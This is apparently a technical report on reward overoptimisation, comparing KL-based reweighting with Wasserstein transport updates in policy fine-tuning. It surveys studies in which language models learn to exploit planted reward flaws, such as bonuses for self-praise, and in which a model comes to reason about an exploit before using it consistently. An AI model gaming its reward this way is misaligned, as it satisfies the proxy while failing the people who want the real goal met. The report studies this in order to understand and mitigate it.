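The curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

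Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence does not raise this limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the limit by about 41 per cent. Their experiments fit the formula closely, but they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training through many updates, so they do not test step size.

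### Early stopping or a different curve

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several weights on the reference penalty and found that true reward depended only on the KL divergence reached. The penalty made the divergence level off earlier but did not increase the true reward at a given divergence. Its effect was akin to early stopping, since an unpenalised run halted at the same divergence would have obtained the same true reward.

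The penalty looked worse when runs were compared by proxy reward, because penalised runs earned more of it at a given KL from the starting policy with no measurable improvement in true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's restraint on each step seemed to lead to less exploitation than an explicit reference penalty, although it slows the growth of KL from the start only indirectly, and they could not explain the difference.

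For exact reweighting with a fixed reward, stopping the unpenalised reweighting flow at time 1/β gives the same policy as optimising with a KL reference penalty of weight β. The best policy under that penalty is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/β), and the flow reaches exactly this policy at time 1/β.

The equivalence does not hold for transport updates, where a KL reference penalty changes which policy training reaches as well as when it stops. In the earlier example with Q = −a²/2 and a start at mean 1 and spread 1, the unpenalised transport flow has a spread of 0.5 when its mean reaches 0.5. The KL-penalised optimum with the same mean has a spread of 0.71, so the flow never passes through it.

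Newer experiments suggest that the curve of true reward against KL from the starting model can move even for language models trained in the usual way. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the true reward. For a model with 1 billion parameters, reference resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets on this curve, although in theory the resets only weaken the penalty. Resets also improved two of the three other models.

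They argue this happens because long training between resets moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy, where small changes in the answer change the score abruptly. They found that the reward model judged the policy's own answers more accurately as the gradients shrank. They used each batch for only one update, so clipping did not affect the result.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different way. A KL penalty restrains all changes to the policy, including useful ones. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to its start, but a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak of true reward at a moderate KL divergence.

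### How exploitation begins

How long a policy takes to find an exploit and how fast the exploit then spreads can vary separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in a reward to measure both. One language model judged the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise.

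The training algorithm and starting model were the same throughout, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the feature and the task, and in two of the eight combinations it did not begin. It began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because ordinary learning then made the feature more common. Once it began, it usually spread within a hundred steps. The exception was a bonus for a rigid format, which the model could produce in only 66 per cent of attempts even when asked to. In that run, the measured onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which reasonable threshold was used.

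Changes in the policy can also precede visible exploitation by many training steps. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a measure of how well the model assessed its own correctness crossed a set threshold at about step 27. The model began to recognise what the proxy rewarded at about step 47, to reason about the exploit at about step 103, and to exploit it consistently at about step 164.

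Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs to study what determines the timing of reward exploitation. Models that exploited the reward more often before training did not necessarily reach the halfway mark earlier. The learning rate, the number of attempts per prompt and the order of the prompts all affected the timing. Prompt orders they chose with a simulator delayed onset by 97 per cent on average, compared with four ordinary orders.

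Onset also varied by chance. Across eight recipes, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five other runs of the same recipe by 24 per cent on average. Someone comparing two distance measures with one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the measure.

The simulator scales each change in behaviour by the learning rate, and it predicted reasonably well how the onset of exploitation shifted at learning rates that were not in its training runs. This fits the view that smaller steps mainly delay exploitation, measured in number of updates, while the policy follows much the same path.

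### Step size against reference penalty

Theory supports that view when steps are small. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that as the learning rate shrinks, probability ratios stay so close to 1 that clipping never takes effect, and the path of learning is the same to leading order with or without clipping. A reference penalty also pulls the policy toward the reference policy, and this effect does not disappear with smaller steps.

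Most of the recent work on step limits for language models aims for stability instead. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with an exact KL limit for every token and gains roughly 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematical problems. Qi and colleagues derived an improvement bound for their own step limit, which applies to whatever reward training optimises. If that reward is a proxy, the bound guarantees improvement only on the proxy, and a policy can also achieve that by exploiting it.

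Larger steps can change where training ends up. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough for every probability to be calculated exactly. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, the wrong answer had, on average across problems, 12.8 per cent of the probability of the accepted answers. Exact optimisation with a KL reference penalty would leave this share unchanged, because the optimum multiplies the probabilities of both accepted answers to a problem by the same factor.

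Actual training did change the share, by an amount that depended on the learning rate. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, a learning rate of 0.001 left the share about where it started (up 3 ± 5 points), while 0.003 raised it by 60 points. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, both rates lowered the share by about 10 points, but the two largest rates in the test raised it. All runs lasted 400 updates, so the higher rates did more than reach the same outcome sooner.

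These results compare learning rates, not KL or Wasserstein trust regions, and the network had only about 100,000 parameters. But the mechanism is general. When a shared network learns to give a wrong answer on one problem, it becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and training on the problems where the answer is rejected makes it less likely again.

In the same experiment, a reference penalty made results worse where training was already suppressing the errors. When each problem had a different wrong answer, a penalty weight of 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

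Ackermann and colleagues found both effects in larger models that solved school mathematics problems. When a weak language model judged the answers, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty, but rose to 55.5 per cent with a KL reference penalty. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference to that model, while a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 44.2 per cent with the penalty and 52.1 per cent without it.

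## Whether moving actions finds reward errors sooner than reweighting them

Transport and reweighting updates can increase the same proxy reward at a similar rate but reach its errors at different times, because they shift probability in different ways. No theorem establishes which reaches an error first. There are plausible arguments that transport delays exploitation of these errors, that it speeds it up, and that the choice of update affects only the path to a shared end point.

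All three depend on whether the flaw is in the proxy reward or in the critic. A *reward error* is a mistake in the proxy itself, such as a text score that doesn't account for blurred backgrounds. The policy keeps earning proxy reward from the mistake, so more data never corrects it. A *critic error* is a mistake in the learned estimate of future proxy reward. A policy that acts on it earns less than the critic predicted, and new data can correct the critic. Only a reward error leads to reward exploitation, but most of the evidence about learned scores concerns critics.

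### The case that transport delays exploitation

1. Behaviour that exploits the proxy is far from what the policy does now.
2. A transport update charges for distance, and a reweighting update does not.
3. So transport reaches the exploit later.

If the ground cost is c times squared distance, a false gain of height H attracts only actions within a distance of √(H/c), so quadrupling the error only doubles that distance. Reweighting is much more sensitive to the size of an error because it multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q/b) before normalisation, where b is the coefficient of the KL penalty. At b = 0.2, overrating an action by 1 multiplies its weight by about 148. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) bounds the damage that critic errors can do to a policy reweighted this way, and the bound grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by b.

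The first premise often fails. On the coastal road described earlier, a two-degree turn was enough to go over the cliff. The ground cost may also not reflect the exploit at all. For example, if it compares only where the cup ends up, it stays the same when the arm starts slamming the cup down.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a KL penalty limits reweighting partly according to distance. The KL formula contains no distances, but under a Gaussian policy actions far from the mean are rare, and making a rare action common incurs a large KL penalty.

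### The case that transport hastens it

1. A learned score is least accurate for actions that the policy has rarely tried.
2. Transport follows the slope of the score, or searches for its maximum within reach, so it can carry the policy to untried actions.
3. Reweighting only promotes actions that the policy already takes.
4. So transport reaches the errors sooner.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) contrasts two ways of training a policy on a fixed dataset. Following the critic's gradient can steer the policy towards actions with little or no support in the data, while weighted imitation changes only how much each recorded action counts.

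An example in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows how much transport and reweighting can differ. The starting distribution has two equal humps, at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². Transport with a cost of 0.15 times squared distance sends every x to 1 + x/2, which moves the left hump to 0, between the original two. The share of the distribution within 0.5 of zero rises from 1.6 per cent to 42 per cent after transport, but only to 1.7 per cent after reweighting by exp(reward). If the reward came from a model trained on samples from the starting distribution, transport would put nearly half of the outputs in a region where that model had little training data.

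### What happens to critics when policies climb them

Research on overestimation supplies most of the evidence for the first two premises. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that updating a policy along the critic's slope tends to make the critic overrate it. Their argument compares two equally small updates to the same deterministic policy, one along the critic's slope and one along the slope of the true action value. The critic scores the first updated policy at least as high as the second, because the first update raises that score as fast as possible. But the second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic does not underrate the second policy on average, it must overrate the first.

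"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured overestimation in DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return over 1,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to compute training targets. Without this correction, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

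TD3 has a second safeguard against false peaks. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a deterministic policy can overfit to "narrow peaks" in the value estimate, so they add a little noise to the action in each training target. This pushes the critic to give similar actions similar values. Removing the noise lowered the score on Hopper by about 900 points but made almost no difference on Ant.

The proof also works for two reweighting updates with equal KL budgets, one using the critic's values and the other the true ones. Transport and reweighting both favour actions that the critic overrates, but they select from different ranges of actions. Suppose the critic's errors at different actions are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 1. The most overrated of 30 sampled actions is then overrated by about 2 on average, and the most overrated of 1,000 by about 3.2. A search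 over many untried actions therefore finds larger errors, though the increase is modest.

Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches more directly by exchanging components between SAC, which follows the critic's gradient, and two reweighting methods, MPO and AWR (advantage-weighted regression). Taking the lower of two critics' estimates was one of the main sources of SAC's strong results, but it was hard to transfer to MPO or AWR with any benefit. This would be expected if methods that follow the critic's gradient need more protection from its errors, but the algorithms differ in other ways too, so the evidence is still indirect. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* provides a partial counterexample, since WPO made progress on nearly all of its control tasks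 without the two-critic correction, though with a KL penalty on each step.

Researchers still disagree about how pessimistic the critic should be. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, found that overestimation and underestimation can each be useful, depending on the environment. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) studies an update that uses the critic's slope unusually directly. It hypothesises that the update fails because of critic errors at the policy's own actions, and it penalises high critic values at those actions.

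### Does new data correct the errors in time?

The usual reply to the argument that moving actions finds reward errors sooner is that the critic keeps learning. When the policy moves towards an overrated action, the agent tries that action and gets a lower return than the critic predicted, so the critic's estimate falls. Small steps also keep the policy close to the actions in its data.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and held out 5 per cent of the transitions. They reset the simulator to the held-out states, let the current policy choose new actions, and compared the critic's estimates with what actually followed. The critic's error was larger for these new actions than for the held-out recorded ones, even with two critics and a network design meant to prevent overestimation. The more training updates they made per new observation,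 the more the critic overestimated. Fresh data kept the estimates from diverging completely, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

The reply therefore partly addresses critic errors but hardly addresses reward errors. Data from an exploit confirms that the exploit earns proxy reward. With small steps and plenty of data, the critic becomes accurate near the policy, so it reproduces any false slope in the proxy, and the policy climbs that slope.

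Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, so the critic's errors cannot be corrected. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained a critic this way and then derived policies from it by different methods. AWR imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage. The other main method, DDPG+BC, moves the policy's actions up the critic's gradient while an imitation term keeps them near the recorded actions. DDPG+BC did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of 16 settings, and on one walking task it scored 191 against 99. This suggests that following the critic's gradient is not generally harmful, even when the critic cannot be corrected.

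Park and colleagues attribute part of this success to DDPG+BC's ability to extrapolate beyond the range that the recorded actions span, whereas AWR's actions stay within it. According to the hastening argument, this same freedom leads a policy to reward errors sooner. But AWR overfits, because a few actions with high estimates can dominate training. A recorded action with weight e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². A single action that happened to exploit a reward error could dominate in the same way.

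These results show that extrapolation can improve returns, but under conditions that favour it. Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the imitation term separately for each setting, using the return that the policy actually achieved. Someone training on a proxy cannot do this, because they have no measurements of the true reward. In one of the navigation tasks, weakening the imitation term also made performance depend mainly on how much data the critic had, so the critic's quality mattered more when the policy was less constrained.

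### The case that only the route differs

1. Both methods optimise the same objective, with the same proxy, temperature τ and reference distribution.
2. A single policy maximises that objective, with density proportional to the reference density times exp(Q/τ).
3. Both flows converge to that policy.
4. So both end with the same share of exploiting actions.

The theorems on gradient flows support the third premise when the objective includes an entropy or KL term. But training usually stops long before convergence, and a transport flow can stay at a local peak for a very long time. The first premise also excludes the important case where designers use transport distance as the reference penalty, not just to measure the size of each step. That penalty changes the objective and therefore the final policy.

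### A false bump

A small example can test all three arguments. The old policy draws a torque from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is flat except for a steep-sided bump of height H between torques 3.95 and 4.05. The true reward is no higher there than anywhere else. About one in 74,000 samples lands on the bump.

Reweighting by exp(Q/b) multiplies the probability of the bump by exp(H/b) before rescaling. The bump holds half of the probability after rescaling when exp(H/b) is about 74,000, which means H/b is about 11.2.

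An exact transport step with a penalty of c times squared distance moves an action to the bump if H exceeds the penalty for that move. The bump's near edge is 3.95 from zero torque, so once H/c reaches about 15.6 (3.95 squared), the step moves every torque above 0, which is half of the probability.

Without an entropy bonus, the infinitesimal transport flow does not move any probability mass that lies outside the bump, because it follows the slope of the proxy reward at each action, and that slope is zero outside the bump.

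The thresholds for half of the probability respond differently to changes in the example:

| Position and width of the bump | Spread of old policy | Reweighting: H/b | Exact transport: H/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 4, width 0.1 | 1 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| at 2, width 0.1 | 1 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| at 8, width 0.1 | 1 | 35.2 | 63.2 |
| at 4, width 0.001 | 1 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| at 4, width 0.1 | 0.1 | 785 | 15.6 |

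Both thresholds rise steeply with distance, which confirms that reweighting also resists distant reward errors when the policy is Gaussian. Reweighting resists narrow errors too, because few samples land on them, while width barely affects transport. When the old policy is narrow, reweighting hardly ever reaches the error, but the transport threshold does not change.

Step size matters far more for transport than for reweighting. Suppose 100 smaller updates replace the single one, each with a penalty 100 times as large. The reweighting factors multiply to the same total, so half of the probability still reaches the bump. Each transport step, however, moves probability to the bump only from torques within 0.4 of its edge. The first step empties that range and the other 99 change nothing, so 0.02 per cent of the probability reaches the bump instead of 50 per cent. Small transport steps therefore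 keep the policy away from an isolated exploit rather than just slowing its approach, at least while the proxy stays flat in between.

An algorithm must find the bump before a transport step, however large, can move actions there. Moitra and colleagues show that the search for each action's best destination is efficient when the reward is concave, or when it depends smoothly on only a few directions. In the second case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of directions. A narrow bump somewhere in the action space of a humanoid with 21 joints fits neither case well. Practical algorithms search less thoroughly. One version of Terpin and colleagues' method compared at most 32 sampled actions. If those came from the old policy in this example, the chance that any of them hit the bump would be 0.04 per cent. A search that samples from the old policy depends on the actions that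 policy already takes, much as reweighting does.

### A broad false slope

Now suppose the proxy reward rises by g per unit of torque while the true reward stays flat. Reweighting and an exact transport step both shift the Gaussian without changing its spread. Reweighting gives it a mean of g/b, while the transport step moves every torque by g/(2c). The infinitesimal flow starts drifting immediately at speed g and needs no jump.

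With a spread of 1, the two methods pass through exactly the same policies. For any other spread s, the reweighting shift is g · s²/b, and the transport shift is still g/(2c). Narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.1 slows the reweighting drift by a factor of 100 and leaves the transport drift unchanged, so a nearly deterministic policy follows a false reward slope faster under transport. This is the clearest case for the argument that transport finds reward errors sooner, and it involves no untried peak or long jump.

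Practical algorithms behave more like the slope example than the bump example, because most of them use a Gaussian policy, which cannot stay at 0 and also put half its probability at 4. WPO moves the mean by the average slope over the policy. For the bump, that average is only 0.000054H, all of it from the bump's steep sides. A broad slope that rises by the same height H over four units gives 0.25H, about 4,600 times as much. The ordinary policy gradient gives the same averages, since for a Gaussian policy it equals the WPO update in expectation. With either method, broad errors in a proxy are therefore much more likely than isolated spikes to cause early drift.

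### Why the two prices are not comparable

The comparison between 11.2 and 15.6 in the table depends on the unit of torque, so it does not show that reweighting finds the bump first. The coefficient b has units of reward, so H/b is a pure number, but c has units of reward per squared torque, so H/c has units of squared torque. Recording the torques in tenths of a newton-metre instead of newton-metres turns an H/c of 16 into 1,600 and leaves H/b unchanged.

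One way to compare the penalties is to set b = 2cs², which makes both methods respond equally to a gentle slope. With a spread of 1, the threshold for the bump at 4 is then H = 7.8b for transport and 11.2b for reweighting, so a single large transport step now reaches the false bump at a lower height. The gap, in units of b, is roughly log( s√(2π)/w ), where w is the width of the bump, so it is largest when the bump is very narrow compared with the policy. As before, if the step is split into many small ones, reweighting reaches the bump at a lower height than transport.

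The answer changes with the measure used to compare the updates. When half of the probability is on the bump, the W2 distance from the old policy is 2.39 for the reweighted policy and 2.27 for the transported one. The KL divergence (new ‖ old) is 4.9 for reweighting but enormous for transport, which concentrates half of the probability at the bump's near edge. Both updates gain H/2 in proxy reward. As with the two flows earlier, each exact update does best under its own distance, so it will always appear to exploit the error faster by that measure.

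*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fine-tuning image generators with a transport penalty, compares the optimum under reweighting with the optimum under transport for a broader bump. The starting distribution is again a standard Gaussian, and the reward is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width 2.25. With the bump centred at 4.75, the expected reward is 0.142 at the start, 0.367 after reweighting and 0.617 after transport. The gap between the methods grows as the bump moves further out. Mammadov and colleagues treat the reward as genuine and count this as an advantage of transport, but if the bump were a reward error, the same figures would show how much each method exploits it.

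Both objectives multiply the reward by 7, but reweighting subtracts a KL divergence and transport subtracts a transport cost. A designer could remove the difference in expected reward by raising the reweighting multiplier to about 11. The example does show that the two methods produce differently shaped distributions.

### The same end, reached at different times

Adding a KL reference penalty to the bump example tests the argument about a shared end point. Suppose the penalty keeps the policy near the old one with weight τ, and H = 12τ. Both flows then reach the same final policy, which puts 69 per cent of its probability on the false bump. They also correct a small shift of the mean at the same rate, so in this case their times can be compared directly.

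The reweighting flow has half of its probability on the bump by time 2.7/τ. The transport flow takes until roughly 1,500/τ to do the same, because it depends on random noise to carry actions out to 3.95 against the pull of the reference penalty. The two flows reach the same final policy in theory, but any realistic training run would end between these two times, when the reweighting flow would be exploiting the bump heavily and the transport flow would have barely started to.

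On the false slope, the two flows agree at every moment, and under the same penalty both have a mean of (g/τ) · (1 − e^(−τt)) at time t. The shape of the error therefore determines whether the shared end point matters.

### Outputs with equal proxy reward

So far the examples have measured how much probability reaches a flaw. A proxy also leaves many qualities unmeasured, and the two methods treat those differently. Mammadov and colleagues point out that reweighting multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with equal reward by the same factor. For outputs x and y with the same reward,

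new(x) / new(y) = old(x) / old(y),

however strongly training favours the reward. Among outputs with equal reward, the policy keeps its starting distribution. If the rewards differ slightly, by 0.01 with b = 0.1, say, the ratio changes by only about 10 per cent. Transport has no such property, since it can move probability from one output to another with the same reward or send all improved outputs to one particular kind.

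Suppose an image generator's proxy reward is 1 when software can read the text in an image and 0 when it cannot. At the start, 80 per cent of images are clean but illegible, 18 per cent are clean and legible, and 2 per cent are noisy and legible. Reweighting can make every image legible, but nine in ten legible images will still be clean, so the noisy share can rise from 2 per cent to at most 10 per cent.

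Under transport, the result depends on the ground cost. If adding noise is the shortest way to make an illegible image readable, every illegible image becomes noisy, and the share of noisy images rises to 82 per cent. If sharpening the letters is shorter, the share stays at 2 per cent, which is better than reweighting can achieve. Transport preserves unmeasured qualities when losing them would require a long move, so a designer who chooses the ground cost also decides, perhaps unknowingly, which of those qualities to protect.

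Reweighting needs no such choice, but its protection depends on what share of the starting model's high-scoring outputs is acceptable. If most of them are acceptable, most will still be acceptable after optimisation. In the bump example every high-scoring action is an exploit, so the equal-reward property offers no protection.

Real training also differs from exact reweighting because a neural network shares its parameters across outputs. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, this sharing was enough to make wrong answers more likely relative to correct ones with the same reward.

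## Experiments that bear on reward exploitation

No published experiment appears to have trained one policy with KL updates and another with Wasserstein updates on the same flawed reward while tracking the true reward. The robot studies described so far, including *JKO-GRPO*, scored policies by the training reward, so they could not reveal exploitation. The closest evidence comes from image generators and language models, where researchers often also score outputs with measures not used in training. Most of these studies use Wasserstein distance to penalise distance from a reference rather than to limit each step, and several measure diversity, which can fall without any exploitation.

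### Collapse and exploitation

A policy *collapses* when its outputs become nearly identical. For example, an image generator meant to draw even digits has collapsed if it draws the same perfect 4 every time after training, but it is not exploiting the reward unless its designers also wanted variety. If it draws many different scribbles that a classifier mistakes for even digits, it is exploiting the reward without collapsing.

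The two often appear together, as in the text-recognition example from the start of this report. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, for 600 steps on the text score. They then rated its images with five other scores, including PickScore and HPSv3, two models that predict which images people prefer.

| Training | Text score (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
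|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| no penalty, advantages not divided by their spread | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL reference penalty, advantages not divided by their spread | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| full GARDO method | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Without a penalty, all five held-out scores fell while the text score rose. This is good evidence of exploitation, although the held-out scores are also only proxies for what people want. A KL reference penalty kept all five above their starting values, but the text score was lower than without the penalty.

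Flow-GRPO caused part of the damage by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. When a group of similar images has almost equal rewards, this turns tiny differences into large advantages. Removing the division recovered some of the lost quality without changing the distance measure.

The full method, GARDO, applies its KL penalty only to the images that the text score ranks much higher than two other reward models do, which are about a tenth of the total. It also resets the reference model from time to time and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO reached the same text score as unpenalised training with much better held-out scores, so it did more than stop training early. But it also had more information, because it used the two extra reward models to identify suspicious images. Those two models are among the five held-out scores,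 so PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests.

A second task, with GenEval as the reward, shows why diversity is a poor measure of exploitation. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers and positions. GARDO raised diversity from 21.84 to 24.95, but image quality as scored by HPSv3 fell slightly, from 9.70 to 9.27.

### Why repeated reweighting collapses

GARDO uses no Wasserstein distance. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, do use one, as a reference penalty against collapse. Their underlying method is a reweighting update for flow-matching image generators. In each round, the generator draws images, gives each a weight of exp(τ · reward), and trains to reproduce the weighted batch. If it fits every batch perfectly, its density after N rounds is proportional to

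starting density · exp( N · τ · reward ).

This formula does not stop probability from concentrating on the highest-reward images. Suppose a digit classifier gives one image a reward of 1.00 and another 0.99, with τ = 10. One round makes the first image about 11 per cent more likely relative to the second. After 100 rounds, its relative probability is about 22,000 times higher than at the start. If one image has the highest reward, it eventually receives all the probability. Images with equal rewards would keep their starting proportions, but a neural classifier rarely gives two images exactly the same score.

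To prevent this, Fan and colleagues penalise W2 distance from the original generator. Computing W2 between two distributions of images is impractical, so they derive an upper bound. Start both generators from the same noise, and let each follow its own velocity. The pairs of finished images form a coupling, so their average squared distance is at least W2². If nearby points in the original flow separate at a rate of at most L, then

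W2² ≤ e^(2L) · average of ∫ | v_new − v_original |² du,

where u runs from noise to the finished image. Training adds α times the squared velocity difference to the loss. The factor e^(2L) is a constant, so α absorbs it, but it can make the bound very loose. With L = 3 it is already about 400.

Fan and colleagues first trained a generator of handwritten digits with a reward for even ones. At τ = 10, training without the penalty collapsed, while a penalty weight of α = 0.8 preserved variety with little loss of reward. On small photographs with a reward for image compression, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the final reward and kept the generator closer to its starting point. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3 to match written descriptions, using their own method and two others that fine-tune on high-reward samples. Each method produced nearly identical pictures without the penalty, and adding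 it prevented this.

These results show that a reference penalty can prevent collapse, but they do not compare W2 with KL. Fan and colleagues avoid KL because computing the density of a flow-matching model takes too much computation. In theory, a KL reference penalty would also prevent the collapse, because its optimum does not depend on how long training runs. Transport updates do not remove the need for a penalty, since WPO also collapsed early without its KL penalty.

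The experiments also don't show whether the model exploits the reward, because they measure the training reward and diversity but not a separate true reward. Diverse images could all exploit the same weakness in the classifier.

### When KL and transport penalties look alike

For flow-based image generators, a KL penalty can have almost the same formula as this W2 bound. Mammadov and colleagues used a version of Flow-GRPO as a baseline, and its penalty compares the trained and original models' Gaussians at each noisy sampling step. These Gaussians have equal variance, so the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, as with the torque policies of equal spread. The means differ only because the models' velocities differ, so this penalty also adds up squared velocity differences, with a weight that depends on the noise at each step.

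The noise explains why similar formulas can lead to different optimal policies. With a suitable noise schedule, the optimum under the KL penalty is a reweighted version of the starting distribution. Mammadov and colleagues show that, after rescaling, their transport objective is the limit of this kind of problem as the noise shrinks to zero. So an experiment that compares an image method labelled "KL" with one labelled "Wasserstein" may partly be comparing noisy with noise-free sampling.

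### Held-out scores under a transport penalty

The method of Mammadov and colleagues, Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, adds a steering velocity u to the original flow and maximises

λ · average reward − average of ½ ∫ |u|² dt.

Steering turns each noise sample into the image that best balances reward against steering cost, instead of the image the original model would have made from it. The transport cost is again a reference penalty, here for departing from the pre-trained flow.

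In an early version, training could raise the reward while avoiding this penalty. The network outputs a velocity at each moment, but it can also jump straight from noise to a finished image. The steering cost depends on the velocity, while the reward depends on the image produced by the jump. When Mammadov and colleagues optimised the objective directly, the jump could produce images with higher reward while the velocity failed to learn the path that should have led to them. They call this a reward-hacking failure. In the final method, the velocity learns from an estimate of the best steering direction, and a separate loss keeps the jumps consistent with the velocity.

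The training reward was HPSv2, an earlier model of human image preferences. Two similar models, PickScore and ImageReward, provided held-out scores. The next table covers text-to-image generation with 50 sampling steps. Adjoint Matching is a KL-based method that uses the gradient of the reward, whereas Flow-GRPO uses only the reward's value.

| Method | HPSv2 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
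|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow maps | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

Both held-out scores rose under every method, so these results show no sign of exploitation. The transport method's gain on the trained score, HPSv2, was about 50% larger than Adjoint Matching's, but its gain on each held-out score was only about 10% larger. Diminishing returns like these are common on the rising part of an overoptimisation curve, before true reward peaks. Adjoint Matching might have shown them too if it had been trained to the same HPSv2 score.

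Results are less reassuring on ImageNet, where the model generates images of a named class of object. The comparison there includes variational flow maps (VFM), a method that generates an image in a single step.

| Method and sampling steps | HPSv2 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model, 250 | 0.218 | 19.45 | −0.252 | 0.841 |
| Adjoint Matching, 250 | 0.243 | 20.26 | 0.005 | 0.453 |
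| VFM, 1 | 0.307 | 20.91 | 0.860 | 0.482 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, 1 | 0.319 | 20.24 | 0.612 | 0.482 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, 250 | 0.330 | 20.45 | 0.718 | 0.460 |

The transport method led on HPSv2, the score it trained on, but trailed VFM on both held-out scores. Some of its extra HPSv2 reward therefore probably reflects features particular to that score. Its held-out scores were still well above the starting model's, so true reward had probably not fallen below its starting level. All three scores come from models of human preference that may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than fresh human ratings would be.

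Diversity fell by over 40 per cent under every method in this table, with no clear advantage for transport. How the reward gradient was computed mattered more. The exact gradient passes back through the jump from noise to image, but the image experiments used a simpler gradient taken at the finished image. In a matched text-to-image test, the simpler version raised diversity from 0.163 to 0.195 and raised HPSv2. This gain in diversity is several times the difference between the transport method and Adjoint Matching in the text-to-image table.

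### Small steps towards a moving target

Among the image studies, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a Wasserstein trust region. Its method takes JKO steps that reduce the generator's divergence from a target distribution, while W2 restrains each step. The target is proportional to the generator's density times exp(β · reward).

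Hwang and colleagues rebuild the target from the current generator as training proceeds, because they found that a fixed target became increasingly mismatched with the generator and made training less stable. With a fixed target based on the original generator, small steps would only delay reaching the policy that a KL reference penalty gives. With a rebuilt target, the reweighting would compound from round to round if each round reached its target, as it does without a reference penalty. The W2 term slows this compounding but does not anchor the generator to its starting point.

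Hwang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, do not support their claim that the small, conservative changes mitigate reward exploitation and collapse. Each cell below gives the training reward and then FID, which measures how far the generated images are from real ones (lower is better). The comparison methods are DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse images, and reward-weighted regression.

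| Reward for images that | Starting model | Wasserstein steps | DPO | Reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are hard to compress | 1.30, 2.9 | 1.62, 55.9 | 1.36, 17.5 | 0.92, 162.1 |
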